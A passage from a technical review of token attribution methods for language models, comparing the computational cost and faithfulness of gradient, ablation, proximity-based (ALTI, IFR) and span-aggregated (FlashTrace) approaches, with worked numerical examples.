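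The plain sum estimates how much a source changed the probability of the whole span, so it is the natural choice if faithfulness is tested by ablation of the whole span. Absolute values reveal sources that raised or lowered the probability of some part of the span. A practical compromise is to run a linear method on the whole span first, then separately on any phrase where cancellation seems likely.

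Taking absolute values doesn't require a rerun for every target token if it happens after the sum over target tokens. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses Integrated Gradients to find which parts of a chain of reasoning influenced the final answer. It sums the absolute scores of the tokens in each segment to get the segment's strength, and separately measures how consistently those scores have the same sign. A segment with mixed signs may contain a wrong attempt that helped the model find the right solution, and a plain sum could hide this because positive and negative scores cancel. Both measures combine scores across source tokens, and a single run on the answer gives all of those scores.

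The loop is also necessary to compute the pairwise matrix, which has a separate score for every combination of source and target token. Walker and Ewetz need a similar matrix for CAGE, which builds a graph of how the prompt and each earlier piece of generated text influenced each later piece. A single total for the whole output would not show which part of the prompt influenced which reasoning step. CAGE also scales the influences on each piece to sum to one, which is another nonlinear step. But it works with sentences, so a linear method needs only one run per sentence, or 40 runs for 1,000 tokens in 40 sentences.

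Software libraries differ in how much they rely on this matrix. *Inseq* (2023), which presents a Python library for explaining generated text, describes attribution for generation as a compute-intensive iteration that produces a matrix of every input against every generated token. Captum, a library from Meta, by default attributes the sum of a given multi-token string's log-probabilities. In Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* tutorial, an ablation run returns scores for the entire sequence and for each generated token. With a gradient method, those per-token scores would take a backward pass each, so a user who wants only the total should check that the library isn't computing the whole matrix first. Google's Sequence Salience, described in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024), lets users select a whole sequence to explain.

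### Ablation repeats over sources instead

Ablation takes one forward pass per altered text, however long the span is, so the number of passes depends on the number of sources. A longer span only makes each pass longer. With 7,000 context tokens as sources, leave-one-out takes 7,001 passes, including one for the intact text. Pan and colleagues therefore remove whole sentences, which they say typically cuts the running time by a factor of 20 to 50.

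For methods that remove several sources at once, the researcher chooses how many passes to run. Admoni and colleagues used 500 random ablations per text for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the results. Exact Shapley values require every possible combination of sources, about a million for 20 sentences, so Miglani and colleagues use random sampling.

Ablation needs no further passes to produce the matrix, since each pass already gives the effect on every target token. Nonlinear steps don't require further passes either. ReAGent, for example, uses a nonlinear distance to measure how far the model's output distribution moves, and it can do this at all target positions in the same pass.

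The table compares the work for $S$ sources and $M$ target tokens, excluding the initial forward pass for the gradient methods. Proximity scores use stored vectors from one forward pass, but they include a norm and a cut-off at zero for each target token.

| Method | One total score per source | Separate scores for each target token |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input or AttnLRP | 1 backward pass | $M$ backward passes |
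| Integrated Gradients, 20 points | 20 gradient computations | $20M$ gradient computations |
| Leave-one-out | $S + 1$ forward passes | $S + 1$ forward passes |
| LIME, 500 samples | 500 forward passes | 500 forward passes |
| Proximity scores, token by token | $M$ rounds of scoring | $M$ rounds of scoring |

### HETA: second derivatives for each target token

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that gradients miss some influences altogether. Their example is the function $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at the point where both inputs are 0. The gradient there is zero, yet raising $x_1$ to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1. They propose to add second derivatives, which measure how the gradient itself changes. But in this example the second derivatives are zero as well, so it is a better argument for masking inputs than for measuring curvature.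 HETA does both. Its score for source $i$ and a target token at position $T$ is

$$\text{Attr}(i \to T) = G_T(i)\,\big(\beta\, C_T(i) + \gamma\, I_T(i)\big).$$

The gate $G_T(i)$ tracks attention from the source to the target through the layers, accounts for the size of the value vectors, and sums to one over the sources. $C_T(i)$ is the curvature, an L1 norm of second derivatives of the target's log-probability. $I_T(i)$ measures how much the prediction at the target position changes when the source is masked. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both default to 0.5.

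For a span of $M$ tokens starting at position $T$, Pramanik and colleagues add up the scores:

$$\text{Attr}_{\text{span}}(i) = \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} G_{T+k}(i)\,\big(\beta\, C_{T+k}(i) + \gamma\, I_{T+k}(i)\big).$$

HETA has to repeat its curvature computation for every target token, because it takes a norm of each token's curvature and multiplies it by that token's own gate before adding. Curvatures of opposite sign from different tokens therefore cannot cancel. Pramanik and colleagues describe the target as the joint log-probability of the span. Second derivatives are linear, so a program could compute the curvature of that summed log-probability directly, but HETA's formula does not use it. The same masking passes can be used for every target token. Pramanik and colleagues say the total computation grows roughly linearly with the length of the span.

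HETA also needs further passes through the network for every source. It estimates each source's part of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors. This avoids storing the full matrix, which would have about 4.2 million rows and as many columns for 1,024 tokens in a model of width 4,096.

To reduce computation, the low-rank version keeps only the 64 strongest directions of the Hessian. The windowed version splits the text into overlapping 512-token pieces, so it can miss interactions over longer distances. The table gives results for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with times in seconds per 1,000 examples. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, measures how far the output's probability falls when the top-ranked tokens are deleted, and higher is better.

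| Version of HETA | Time at 1,024 tokens | AOPC | Time at 2,048 tokens | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 455 | 0.61 | 1,280 | 0.60 |
| Low-rank | 330 | 0.59 | 850 | 0.58 |
| Windowed | 295 | 0.55 | 690 | 0.56 |
| Low-rank and windowed | 245 | 0.58 | 610 | 0.59 |

The combined version takes about half as long as the full version and loses little accuracy. It also scores better than windowing alone, which is odd because it adds another approximation.

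The relative savings are plausible, but the absolute times are hard to believe and are not a reliable guide to how long HETA would take. The paper reports 455 seconds for 1,000 examples, which is less than half a second each. Masking each of 1,024 tokens takes 1,024 forward passes, which would need about 40 seconds per example on the A100 chip that Pramanik and colleagues used, even at its theoretical peak speed. Perhaps the measured program masked far fewer tokens than the published algorithm does. The paper also reports the same 455 seconds for texts of 512 tokens, and a second set of results at 2,048 tokens has lower AOPC values, 0.58 for the full version and 0.55 for the combined one.

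It is also unclear how much the second derivatives improve the attributions. On a test of long-range word associations, HETA had a deletion AOPC of 0.60, compared with 0.52 for Integrated Gradients and 0.59 for GiLOT, the strongest alternative in that test. In another experiment, replacing the curvature with squared gradients lowered AOPC from 0.61 to 0.52.

For spans, Pramanik and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.81 for matching the annotated evidence, against 0.63 for ReAGent, the next best method. But the answer spans in that dataset average only 2.3 tokens, short enough that even a per-token loop takes little compute. None of their timing tables varies the span length. If the running time grows linearly with span length, a 1,000-token chain of reasoning would take roughly 1,000 times as long to explain as a single token.

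## How are attention and residual contributions turned into token scores?

Every vector in the residual stream is a sum of terms, each from a known source. Proximity scores and related methods use this to explain a generated token without gradients or ablations. After one forward pass, they compare each term with the total and give the highest scores to the tokens that contributed most to that total. To explain a single token, they start from the vector at the position just before it, because that vector produces the prediction.

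### Splitting a layer's output by source

Putting each head's weighted sum into the update for the residual stream gives a layer's output at position $i$ as a single sum:

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}^h\, v_j^h + m_i, \qquad v_j^h = \text{Norm}(x_j)\, W_V^h W_O^h .$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual input, $m_i$ is the feed-forward output, Norm is the normalisation step, and $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ are the head's learned matrices. With 32 heads and 8,000 tokens of context, the last position receives 256,000 attention terms in every layer, one for each head and source position.

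The residual input and the feed-forward output belong to position $i$. The feed-forward block processes information that attention has brought in from other positions, but it is nonlinear, so its output doesn't split neatly by source. Most of the methods below either keep that output whole or leave it out.

The terms add up exactly to the vector the model computed. The methods differ in how they measure the size of a term, treat the residual input, and connect one layer to the next.

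### Large weights on small vectors

The simplest measure of a term is its attention weight, but this ignores the length of the value vector being weighted. A weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.5 adds a term of length 0.4, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 10 adds one of length 2. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the whole term, $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} v_j \rVert$.

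Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on BERT, an older Google model that reads a whole text at once instead of generating one. BERT places separator tokens between passages, and its heads give them very large weights, although earlier research had found that changing those weights hardly affects the model's predictions. They found that the separators' value vectors tend to be shorter where the weights are larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. When a text contains nothing useful to a head, the head can put its weight on a separator and add almost nothing to the stream.

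Attention weights have a deeper problem in long texts. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that once a text has more tokens than a head has dimensions (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of weights can give the same head output. For example, if the value vectors of three tokens are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

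Multiplying weights by vectors doesn't solve this. The middle token contributes 1.0 under the first set of weights and 0.4 under the second, yet the rest of the model would compute the same thing in both cases. A split by source therefore describes the computation that took place, but other splits would have led to the same answer.

### How much stays in place

Attention terms are only part of the sum, since the residual input carries the position's own vector forward unchanged. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, allows for this by mixing the attention matrix $W_{att}$ (averaged over the heads) with the identity matrix:

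$$A = 0.5\, W_{att} + 0.5\, I .$$

Half of each position's new vector then counts as its own and half as coming through attention. The equal split is an assumption, and Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. They defined a mixing ratio, which compares the length of everything that came from other positions with the length of what came from the position itself:

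$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{context} \rVert}{\lVert \text{context} \rVert + \lVert \text{own} \rVert} .$$

The table gives the average for BERT-base under five ways of measuring it.

| What the measure includes | Share from other positions |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Lengths of attention terms | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, with rollout's equal split | 48.6% |
| Lengths of attention terms and residual input | 22.3% |
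| The same, after normalisation | 18.8% |

By the most complete measure, less than a fifth of a typical vector comes from other positions in any one layer, although attention weights alone suggest that nearly all of it does. This share also ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, so no other fixed split would work well either. These figures come from a model that mostly reproduces its input tokens. A decoder-only model has to predict the next token at every position, so it may draw more on its context.

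### Normalisation as a fixed scaling

Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies learned factors $\gamma$ and offsets $\beta$. Only the division is a problem for splitting a vector into parts, because $\sigma$ depends on all the parts together. The usual solution, as in AttnLRP, is to take $\sigma$ from the forward pass and treat it as a constant. If $x = \sum_k z_k$, then

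$$\text{Norm}(x) = \beta + \sum_k \frac{z_k - \mu(z_k)}{\sigma(x)} \odot \gamma ,$$

so each part passes through normalisation separately. Llama and many other recent models divide by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, which makes the formula simpler still.

This exactly describes the vector the model computed, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a part were missing, because removing one part changes the root mean square that divides the others. For example, the vector (6, 8) is the sum of (6, 0) and (0, 8). Dividing by its root mean square, 7.07, turns the parts into (0.85, 0) and (0, 1.13), which add up to the correct result. Without (6, 0), the root mean square would be 5.66, and the other part would grow to (0, 1.41).

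BERT normalises after adding the residual input, so splitting even a single layer requires assuming fixed scaling. GPT-2 and Llama normalise before each block, so the scaling of $v_j$ depends only on source $j$, and the assumption matters when a method also divides the credit for $x_j$ among its terms from earlier layers. Pan and colleagues argue that the error doesn't build up with depth, since each layer uses its own statistics from the forward pass. That is true of the scaling factors, though actually removing a term would change the factors in every later layer.

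### Measuring a contribution by proximity

The length of a term shows how large it is but not whether it points in the same direction as the total. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, addressed this with a method called ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions). It measures how close a term $z$ comes to the whole sum $y$:

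$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big) .$$

The L1 norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates, so proximity is the amount by which the norm of $y$ would shrink if $z$ were subtracted. Ferrando and colleagues preferred it to Euclidean length because a few coordinates in transformer vectors have unusually large values, and squaring lets them dominate.

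Suppose the vector at a position is $y = (4, 2)$, the sum of the residual input and the terms from two earlier tokens, A and B. The L1 norm of $y$ is 6.

| Term | Vector $z$ | Euclidean length | $y - z$ | Proximity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | (3, 1) | 3.2 | (1, 1) | 6 − 2 = 4 | 0.44 |
| A | (3, 2) | 3.6 | (1, 0) | 6 − 1 = 5 | 0.56 |
| B | (−2, −1) | 2.2 | (6, 3) | 6 − 9 < 0, so 0 | 0 |

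Scores based on length would give B a quarter of the credit, but scores based on proximity give it none, because $y$ would be larger without B.

The last column divides each proximity by the sum of all of them:

$$c_j = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)} .$$

Including the residual in this sum keeps unimportant layers from counting too much. Suppose that in another layer, attention adds only (0.1, 0.1) to a residual input of (3, 1). The source of that term has a proximity of 0.2 and the residual has a proximity of 4.0, so the source gets less than 5% of the credit. Normalising over the attention terms alone would give the source all of the credit.

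Proximity behaves oddly when terms cancel. A term $z = (8, 4)$ points in the same direction as $y$ but is twice as long, so $y - z$ is as long as $y$ and the score is zero. The result also depends on how finely one divides the sum. Suppose A and B are two heads' terms from the same source token. ALTI adds the heads first, which gives (1, 1), a proximity of 2 and a share of one third. Information Flow Routes (IFR), a later method (Ferrando and Voita, 2024), scores each head separately and then adds the shares, which gives the same source 0.56.

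Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on BERT models that classify text. Their main measure, comprehensiveness, is the average fall in the predicted class's probability after deleting the top-ranked tokens, so higher is better. GlobEnc combines Euclidean lengths with rollout.

| Method | Sentences from film reviews | Full film reviews | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
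| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

They also measured how much each part of the change mattered. On the film-review sentences, replacing a term's Euclidean length with its Euclidean distance from the total raised comprehensiveness from 0.134 to 0.300, and switching to the L1 norm then raised it to 0.317. Most of the gain in BERT came from taking direction into account, but the choice of norm mattered more in RoBERTa, a related model. None of these models generates text, so the results are encouraging for language models like Llama but are not direct evidence about them.

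### Carrying scores through the layers

The shares $c_j$ connect positions within one layer, but by the middle layers a position's vector already contains information from several tokens. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT with gradients. After the first layer, a median of 30.6% of a position's vector came from its own input token. By layer 6, at 18% of positions, another token contributed more than the position's own input token. These results suggest much more mixing than the 18.8% per layer that Kobayashi and colleagues reported. The difference is partly due to method, since Brunner and colleagues count each context token separately, while Kobayashi and colleagues add the context terms first, so opposing terms cancel.

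Rollout and ALTI both deal with mixing by multiplying the layers' matrices. If row $i$ of $C^l$ holds the shares that make up position $i$ in layer $l$, then

$$R = C^L \cdot C^{L-1} \cdots C^1$$

gives the share of each input token in each final vector. Each entry of $R$ adds up all the paths from an input token to a final position, and the weight of a path is the product of the shares along it.

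Suppose a text contains the word "spring" followed by a full stop, and the model later has to say when an expedition left. In layer 1, the full stop's vector takes 0.6 of its content from "spring" and keeps 0.4 of its own, while "spring" and the target position keep all of theirs. In layer 2, the target position takes 0.5 from the full stop and 0.1 from "spring", and keeps 0.4. "Spring" therefore reaches the target by two paths, for a total score of $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.4$. The full stop scores $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. The layer 2 shares alone would make the full stop look five times as important as "spring", even though most of what it contributed came from "spring".

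Abnar and Zuidema compared token scores with the effect of blanking out each token in a six-layer model. At the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout, which carries the weights back in this way. On a different model, a sentiment classifier, both methods had correlations close to zero with gradient scores.

Their six-layer model could also attend to later tokens, and they warned that rollout is biased towards early tokens in models that can't. The first position in a decoder-only model has no source but itself, so credit that reaches it stays there. For example, if every position in a three-token text attends equally to itself and all earlier positions, then after two layers of rollout the first token has 32% of the third position's credit and the second token has 24%. After 32 layers the first token has more than 99.9%, even though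 no head gave it more attention than the other available positions. ALTI's matrices have the same property, but the effect builds up more slowly if the residual shares are large. Abnar and Zuidema suggest correcting for the number of positions that each token can attend to.

Multiplication also needs the shares for every pair of positions in every layer, about 32 million pairs per layer for 8,000 tokens, even to explain a single token. Ferrando and Voita's IFR avoids much of this by working backwards from the output:

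1. Start with the target position's vector after the last layer.
2. Compute the share of each term that went into it, treating the feed-forward output as a single term.
3. Keep only the terms whose share is above a threshold, such as 0.04.
4. Repeat for the vectors that those terms came from, down to the input tokens.

IFR produces a graph of the important routes. In one example, GPT-2 Small is given a text in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, and it predicts "Mary". The routes include most of the attention heads that earlier researchers had linked to this task through activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its value from a contrasting text and measures the effect. For a batch of 50 examples, IFR took 5 seconds and an automated patching method took 8 minutes.

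Pan and colleagues compute token scores by taking the normalised proximities for the target in each layer and summing them over heads and layers, without multiplying. This takes little computation because it needs only the terms that arrive at the target. But it credits each source position with whatever its vector contained at the time, including information from other tokens. In the example above, the full stop would get 0.5 and "spring" only 0.1.

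Brunner and colleagues had criticised the similar practice of adding up the attention to a position over several layers, for the same reason. The error should be small if most of a position's vector still comes from its own token, and larger for punctuation and other tokens that collect information from a whole sentence. It may also matter less when the sources are sentences, since a full stop and the word it summarises are usually in the same sentence.

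*FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative, DecompX, that carries the split vectors through the model, including the feed-forward blocks. It doesn't reduce them to single numbers at each layer, so later terms can still cancel earlier ones. The drawback is that every position needs a separate vector for each source.

### What the scores leave out

All these scores measure how much of a source's representation reached the target, not the effect of removing the source. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) similarly treats rollout as a summary of how attention passes information along, not an exact account of how the vectors change.

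The proximity scores don't depend on which token the model chose. If the vector at the target position gives "spring" a probability of 0.6 and "autumn" 0.3, the scores are the same whichever word the program picks. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for ALTI, which can't give separate explanations for different output classes. Gradient methods can, since they start from the probability of a particular token.

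The scores also treat the attention weights as fixed, as LRP with constant weights does, so they omit a token's influence on where a head attends. Value Zeroing, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes as an alternative, sets a source's value vectors to zero and measures how much the layer's output changes. This includes the effect of the feed-forward block, but it also omits the token's influence on the attention weights, which stay fixed.

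The formula deliberately replaces negative values with zero, so the scores omit negative influence. Token B in the example above had a score of zero, yet removing it would have changed the vector from (4, 2) to (6, 3). If B had lowered the probability of a wrong answer, removing it could change the output completely. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that find the important components of a model, uses two measures for this reason. One assesses how well a method finds components that improve performance on a task, and the other how well it finds components with any strong effect, including harmful ones.

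Removing a component can also cause later components to compensate, which makes the removed one look unimportant. Ferrando and Voita count it as an advantage that IFR avoids this self-repair by never intervening on the model. This is an advantage for identifying which computation the model used, but a test of whether the model would still give the same answer without a source should include self-repair.

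IFR finds everything that contributed to a prediction, including heads that are active in almost any text, such as those that copy information from the previous token. Patching instead finds what distinguishes a text from a chosen contrast. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both methods to compare how models process different languages, notes that IFR needs no contrasting texts but tends to find more generic components and larger circuits. Mueller and colleagues included IFR in a benchmark that compares methods using interventions. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the two best attribution methods in that benchmark were both versions of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of an intervention. The benchmark ranks model components rather than source tokens, so it is only indirect evidence about token scores.

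Some applications need a link between a token's contribution and the effect of removing it. Raiyan and colleagues shorten prompts by deleting the tokens with the lowest GlobEnc or DecompX scores. They explicitly assume that deleting token $i$ alone increases the model's loss by at most $C s_i$, where $s_i$ is the token's score and $C$ is a constant for the task. For proximity scores, this would mean that deleting a token with a score of zero never increases the loss, which need not be true of a token like B.

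Their analysis also adds an interaction penalty that grows with the square of the number of deleted tokens. When they deleted the 20% of tokens that GlobEnc scored lowest, Llama-3 8B's accuracy on text classification fell only from 94.9% to 94.2%, but its success rate on mathematical reasoning fell from 78.6% to 50.0%. The scores came from a small BERT model rather than Llama, so some of the decline may reflect differences between the two models.

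## How does summing over the span first remove the repeated work?

Proximity scoring normally repeats its comparisons with the sources for every target token, because each token has its own vector. FlashTrace, which Pan and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, adds the target vectors together first, so each source needs only one comparison. This greatly reduces the computation needed to explain long spans, but the scores differ from those computed token by token.

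For a target span $S$, let $y_i$ be the vector at position $i$ in some layer, and let $z_{j \to i}$ be the term that source $j$ adds to it through one attention head. FlashTrace sums both over the span,

$$Y_S = \sum_{i \in S} y_i, \qquad Z_{j \to S} = \sum_{i \in S} z_{j \to i},$$

and scores the source by the proximity of its summed contribution to the summed target:

$$\text{proximity}(Z_{j \to S}, Y_S) = \max\big(0,\; \lVert Y_S \rVert_1 - \lVert Y_S - Z_{j \to S} \rVert_1\big) .$$

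This is span-wise aggregation. Averaging the vectors instead of summing them would divide every proximity by $M$, but the shares the program computes from the scores would stay the same.

The formulas sum the vectors at the span's own positions, but the vector that predicts a token is one position earlier. Moving the sum back by one position replaces one of its $M$ vectors, which is a small fraction of them on a long span but the whole target on a one-token span.

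### One value vector per source

The definition alone saves nothing, since forming $M$ terms for each source and adding them up would take about as many vector operations as the loop. The saving comes from the structure of attention. Each term is an attention weight times a value vector, $z_{j \to i} = \alpha_{i,j} v_j$, and the value vector is the same for every target position. It can therefore move outside the sum:

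$$Z_{j \to S} = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j = \Big( \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{i,j} \Big)\, v_j = A_j\, v_j .$$

Suppose three target tokens put weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 on a source with the value vector (1, 2). The loop multiplies the vector by each weight to get (0.2, 0.4), (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.6), which add up to (0.6, 1.2). FlashTrace adds the weights first to get 0.6, then multiplies the vector once, with the same result. With 1,000 target tokens, FlashTrace adds 1,000 weights and multiplies the vector only once.

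This step is exact for Llama and Qwen models, where the scaling of $v_j$ depends only on the source. These models also encode word order only in the vectors that a head compares, so it does not change the value vectors.

Tokens inside the span can also be sources, because each token attends to the span tokens before it. These earlier tokens receive scores along with the input. The weight from an earlier position to a later one is zero, so the last token of the span gets weight only from its own position.

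### The steps in each layer

FlashTrace begins with one teacher-forced forward pass over the whole text. It then goes through the layers and does the following in each:

1. Add up the span's vectors as they stand after the attention block, and again as they stand after the feed-forward block.
2. For each head and source, add up the attention weights from all the span's positions.
3. Compute the source's value vector, multiply it by the summed weight, and measure its proximity to the post-attention sum.
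4. Add up the residual inputs of the span's positions and measure their proximity to the same sum.
5. Add up the feed-forward outputs and measure their proximity to the sum after the feed-forward block.
6. Divide each source's proximity by the total for the layer and add the result to the source's running score.

The residual and feed-forward parts need no factorisation, since the program just adds $M$ stored vectors for each.

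In a small example with one head and two target tokens, the first token puts a weight of 0.5 on source A and 0.2 on source B, and the second puts 0.3 on A and 0.4 on B. The remaining weight falls on positions whose value vectors are zero. The residual inputs add up to (2, 1), and the summed target is (3.6, 2.4), with an L1 norm of 6.

| Term | Summed weight | Value vector | Summed contribution | Proximity | Share |
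|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | (2, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Residual | – | – | (2, 1) | 3.0 | 0.5 |

A longer span would change the numbers in the table but would not add any rows.

Pan and colleagues are less clear about how they treat the feed-forward score. In their written description, they divide by the proximities of the sources and the residual. In their pseudocode, they also include the feed-forward score in the normalisation, without giving a formula. The choice affects how much each layer counts, because including the score shrinks every source's share in layers where the feed-forward block dominates. Neither version passes the feed-forward block's credit on to a source.

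### How much work is left

Starting from stored vectors, the loop compares $N$ sources with $M$ targets in each of $L$ layers, and each comparison handles $D$ numbers. That makes $L \cdot M \cdot N \cdot D$ operations. FlashTrace separates the part that depends on the span from the part that depends on the vector width. Each layer needs $M \cdot N$ additions of attention weights and $N \cdot D$ operations on vectors, so the total is

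$$L\,(M N + N D) = L \cdot N \cdot (M + D) .$$

The saving is a factor of $MD/(M+D)$, which is close to $M$ for short spans and never exceeds $D$. The table gives the counts for one layer, with $N = 8{,}000$ and $D = 4{,}096$.

| Span length $M$ | Loop | FlashTrace | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 328 million | 33 million | 10-fold |
| 1,000 | 32.8 billion | 41 million | 804-fold |
| 5,000 | 164 billion | 73 million | 2,252-fold |

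Pan and colleagues call this linear in the context length, and in the conference abstract they go further, describing a reduction from the square of the sequence length to the length itself. This is true only if the span stays the same length as the text grows. The $M \cdot N$ additions remain, as they acknowledge in their appendix, and if the span is a fixed fraction of the text, the number of additions grows with the square of the text's length. Pan and colleagues consider the additions negligible in practice, which is reasonable for the spans of up to 5,000 tokens that they timed. For a span of 100,000 tokens, the additions would outnumber the vector operations in the formula by 24 to one.

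A larger omission is the computation of the value vectors. The forward pass usually caches a shorter version of each one, which still has to be multiplied by a matrix to expand it to the full width $D$. Over all the heads in a layer, this takes about $D^2$ multiplications per source, or $N \cdot D^2$ in total. In the example, that is 134 billion multiplications per layer, compared with 1.3 billion for everything the formula counts, after multiplying by 32 heads (the formula leaves out the number of heads, which affects both methods equally).

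The extra computation doesn't depend on $M$, so span-wise aggregation still needs less arithmetic than looping over the target tokens, but how much less depends on how efficiently the loop is written. A loop that recomputes the value vectors for each of 1,000 target tokens does about 1,000 times as much arithmetic as FlashTrace. A loop that goes layer by layer, computes the value vectors once and reuses them for every target needs about 1,180 billion operations per layer, about nine times FlashTrace's 136 billion. It would probably take more than nine times as long to run, because GPUs are much faster at multiplying matrices than at subtracting long lists of vectors and adding up absolute values.

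The count also excludes the forward pass, in which attention compares every pair of positions. That work grows with the square of the context length for any method that starts with a full pass over the text. "Linear" therefore describes only how part of the scoring grows when the span's length is fixed.

### Summing first can raise or lower a score

Unlike gradients, proximity scores are not linear, so summing first can change them. Two small examples, each with one source and two target tokens, show that summing first can either raise or lower the score.

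| Example | Target vectors | Value vector | Weights | Scores token by token | Span score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) and (−2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0 |
| B | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0 and 0 | 1.2 |

In example A, the source adds (0.5, 0) to both targets. Removing this contribution would shorten the first target from 2 to 1.5, so the source scores 0.5 there. The contribution points away from the second target, so the source scores zero there. The loop gives a total of 0.5, or an average of 0.25. But the two targets add up to (0, 0), and a vector of zero length can't get shorter, so the span score is zero.

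In example B, the source adds (0.5, 0.5) to the first target. Half of that lies along the target and half across it, so removing it leaves (1.5, −0.5), whose L1 norm is still 2. The second target's norm doesn't change either, so the loop gives the source no credit. But the summed target is (2, 2), and the summed contribution of (0.6, 0.6) points in the same direction. Removing it reduces the sum's L1 norm from 4 to 2.8, because the part of each contribution that was off-target for its own token now appears to help the other token.

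A source's contributions cannot cancel each other within a head. Attention weights are never negative, so the contributions are all nonnegative multiples of the same value vector. FlashTrace also scores each head separately, so opposing heads cannot cancel each other either, and all the cancellation comes from the targets.

Pan and colleagues call this risk semantic cancellation and say they did not see it harm results in practice. Their evidence is good average performance across tasks, which doesn't show how often cancellation distorts individual explanations. They do not discuss the inflated scores in example B.

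Total cancellation is unlikely in a real model because transformer vectors tend to share a common direction, and the shared parts add up. Over a long span, though, the shared parts can outweigh the parts specific to each token, even if the specific parts are larger in every token. Suppose each target vector has a shared part of length 1 and a specific part of length 3, and the specific parts point in unrelated directions. Over 1,000 tokens, the shared parts add up to a length of 1,000, while the specific parts add up to only about $3 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 95$. A source that pushes all the tokens the same way then gets more credit than one that supplied a single name or number.

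The sum also gives more influence to target tokens with longer vectors. In the loop, each token's scores are shares of its own total, so a token with a short vector counts as much as any other.

This doesn't prove that the loop is more faithful. Its scores don't measure influence either, and the source in example B might have mattered to both tokens. One of Pan and colleagues' ablations compares the two approaches fairly directly. On MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, FlashTrace without tracing through the reasoning had a RISE of 0.127, against 0.146 for Information Flow Routes averaged over the answer tokens. Summing first did no visible harm there. But the questions ask for things like a date, so the answers are probably short, and cancellation and shared directions matter most in long spans.

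### Adding up the layers

Rollout and ALTI multiply the layers' tables of shares, whereas FlashTrace adds its scores from all heads and layers. According to *SkipPLUS* (2024), rollout works with any attribution method that produces a table of scores from every position to every other position in each layer. FlashTrace has only one row of this table per layer, containing the shares for the span as a whole. Pan and colleagues write in their main text that the framework they build on applies proximity recursively through the network's components, but the algorithm in their appendix only adds the scores.

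Besides causing the error described earlier with "spring" and the full stop, addition gives the early layers a lot of weight. Suppose that in each of 36 layers, 80% of the target comes from the residual input and 20% from attention. Under multiplication, the first layer's attention contribution passes through 35 more layers, each of which keeps 80% of the credit, so its weight shrinks by a factor of about 2,500. Addition gives the first layer the same weight as the last.

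The factorisation would also allow a program to instead treat the shares from one layer as weights on positions, form a weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, and use that sum as the target in the layer below. Pan and colleagues use weighted sums this way to move from the answer back to the reasoning, but not between layers. Doing so between layers would take about $N^2$ additions per head and layer, which is still little work compared with computing the value vectors. However, each sum would mix even more unrelated vectors, leaving more room for the distortions in examples A and B.

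*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method that keeps the signs and passes credit through every layer. It attributes the summed log-probability $F$ of the span. The method runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original input and once with an end-of-sequence token in place of every source token, then divides the difference $\Delta F$ among the sources.

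To do this, they work backwards as in ordinary backpropagation but replace each derivative with a secant slope, the change in an operation's output divided by the change in its input. For $h = a^2$, if $a$ is 1 in the masked run and 3 in the original, $h$ rises from 1 to 9 and the secant slope is 4. Multiplying this slope by the input change of 2 gives exactly the observed change of 8. The derivative at 3 is 6, which would give 12 instead.

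When two inputs of a product change together, DeltaTrace splits the joint effect equally. For attention weights $P$ and values $V$, this gives

$$\Delta (PV) = \bar P\, \Delta V + \Delta P\, \bar V ,$$

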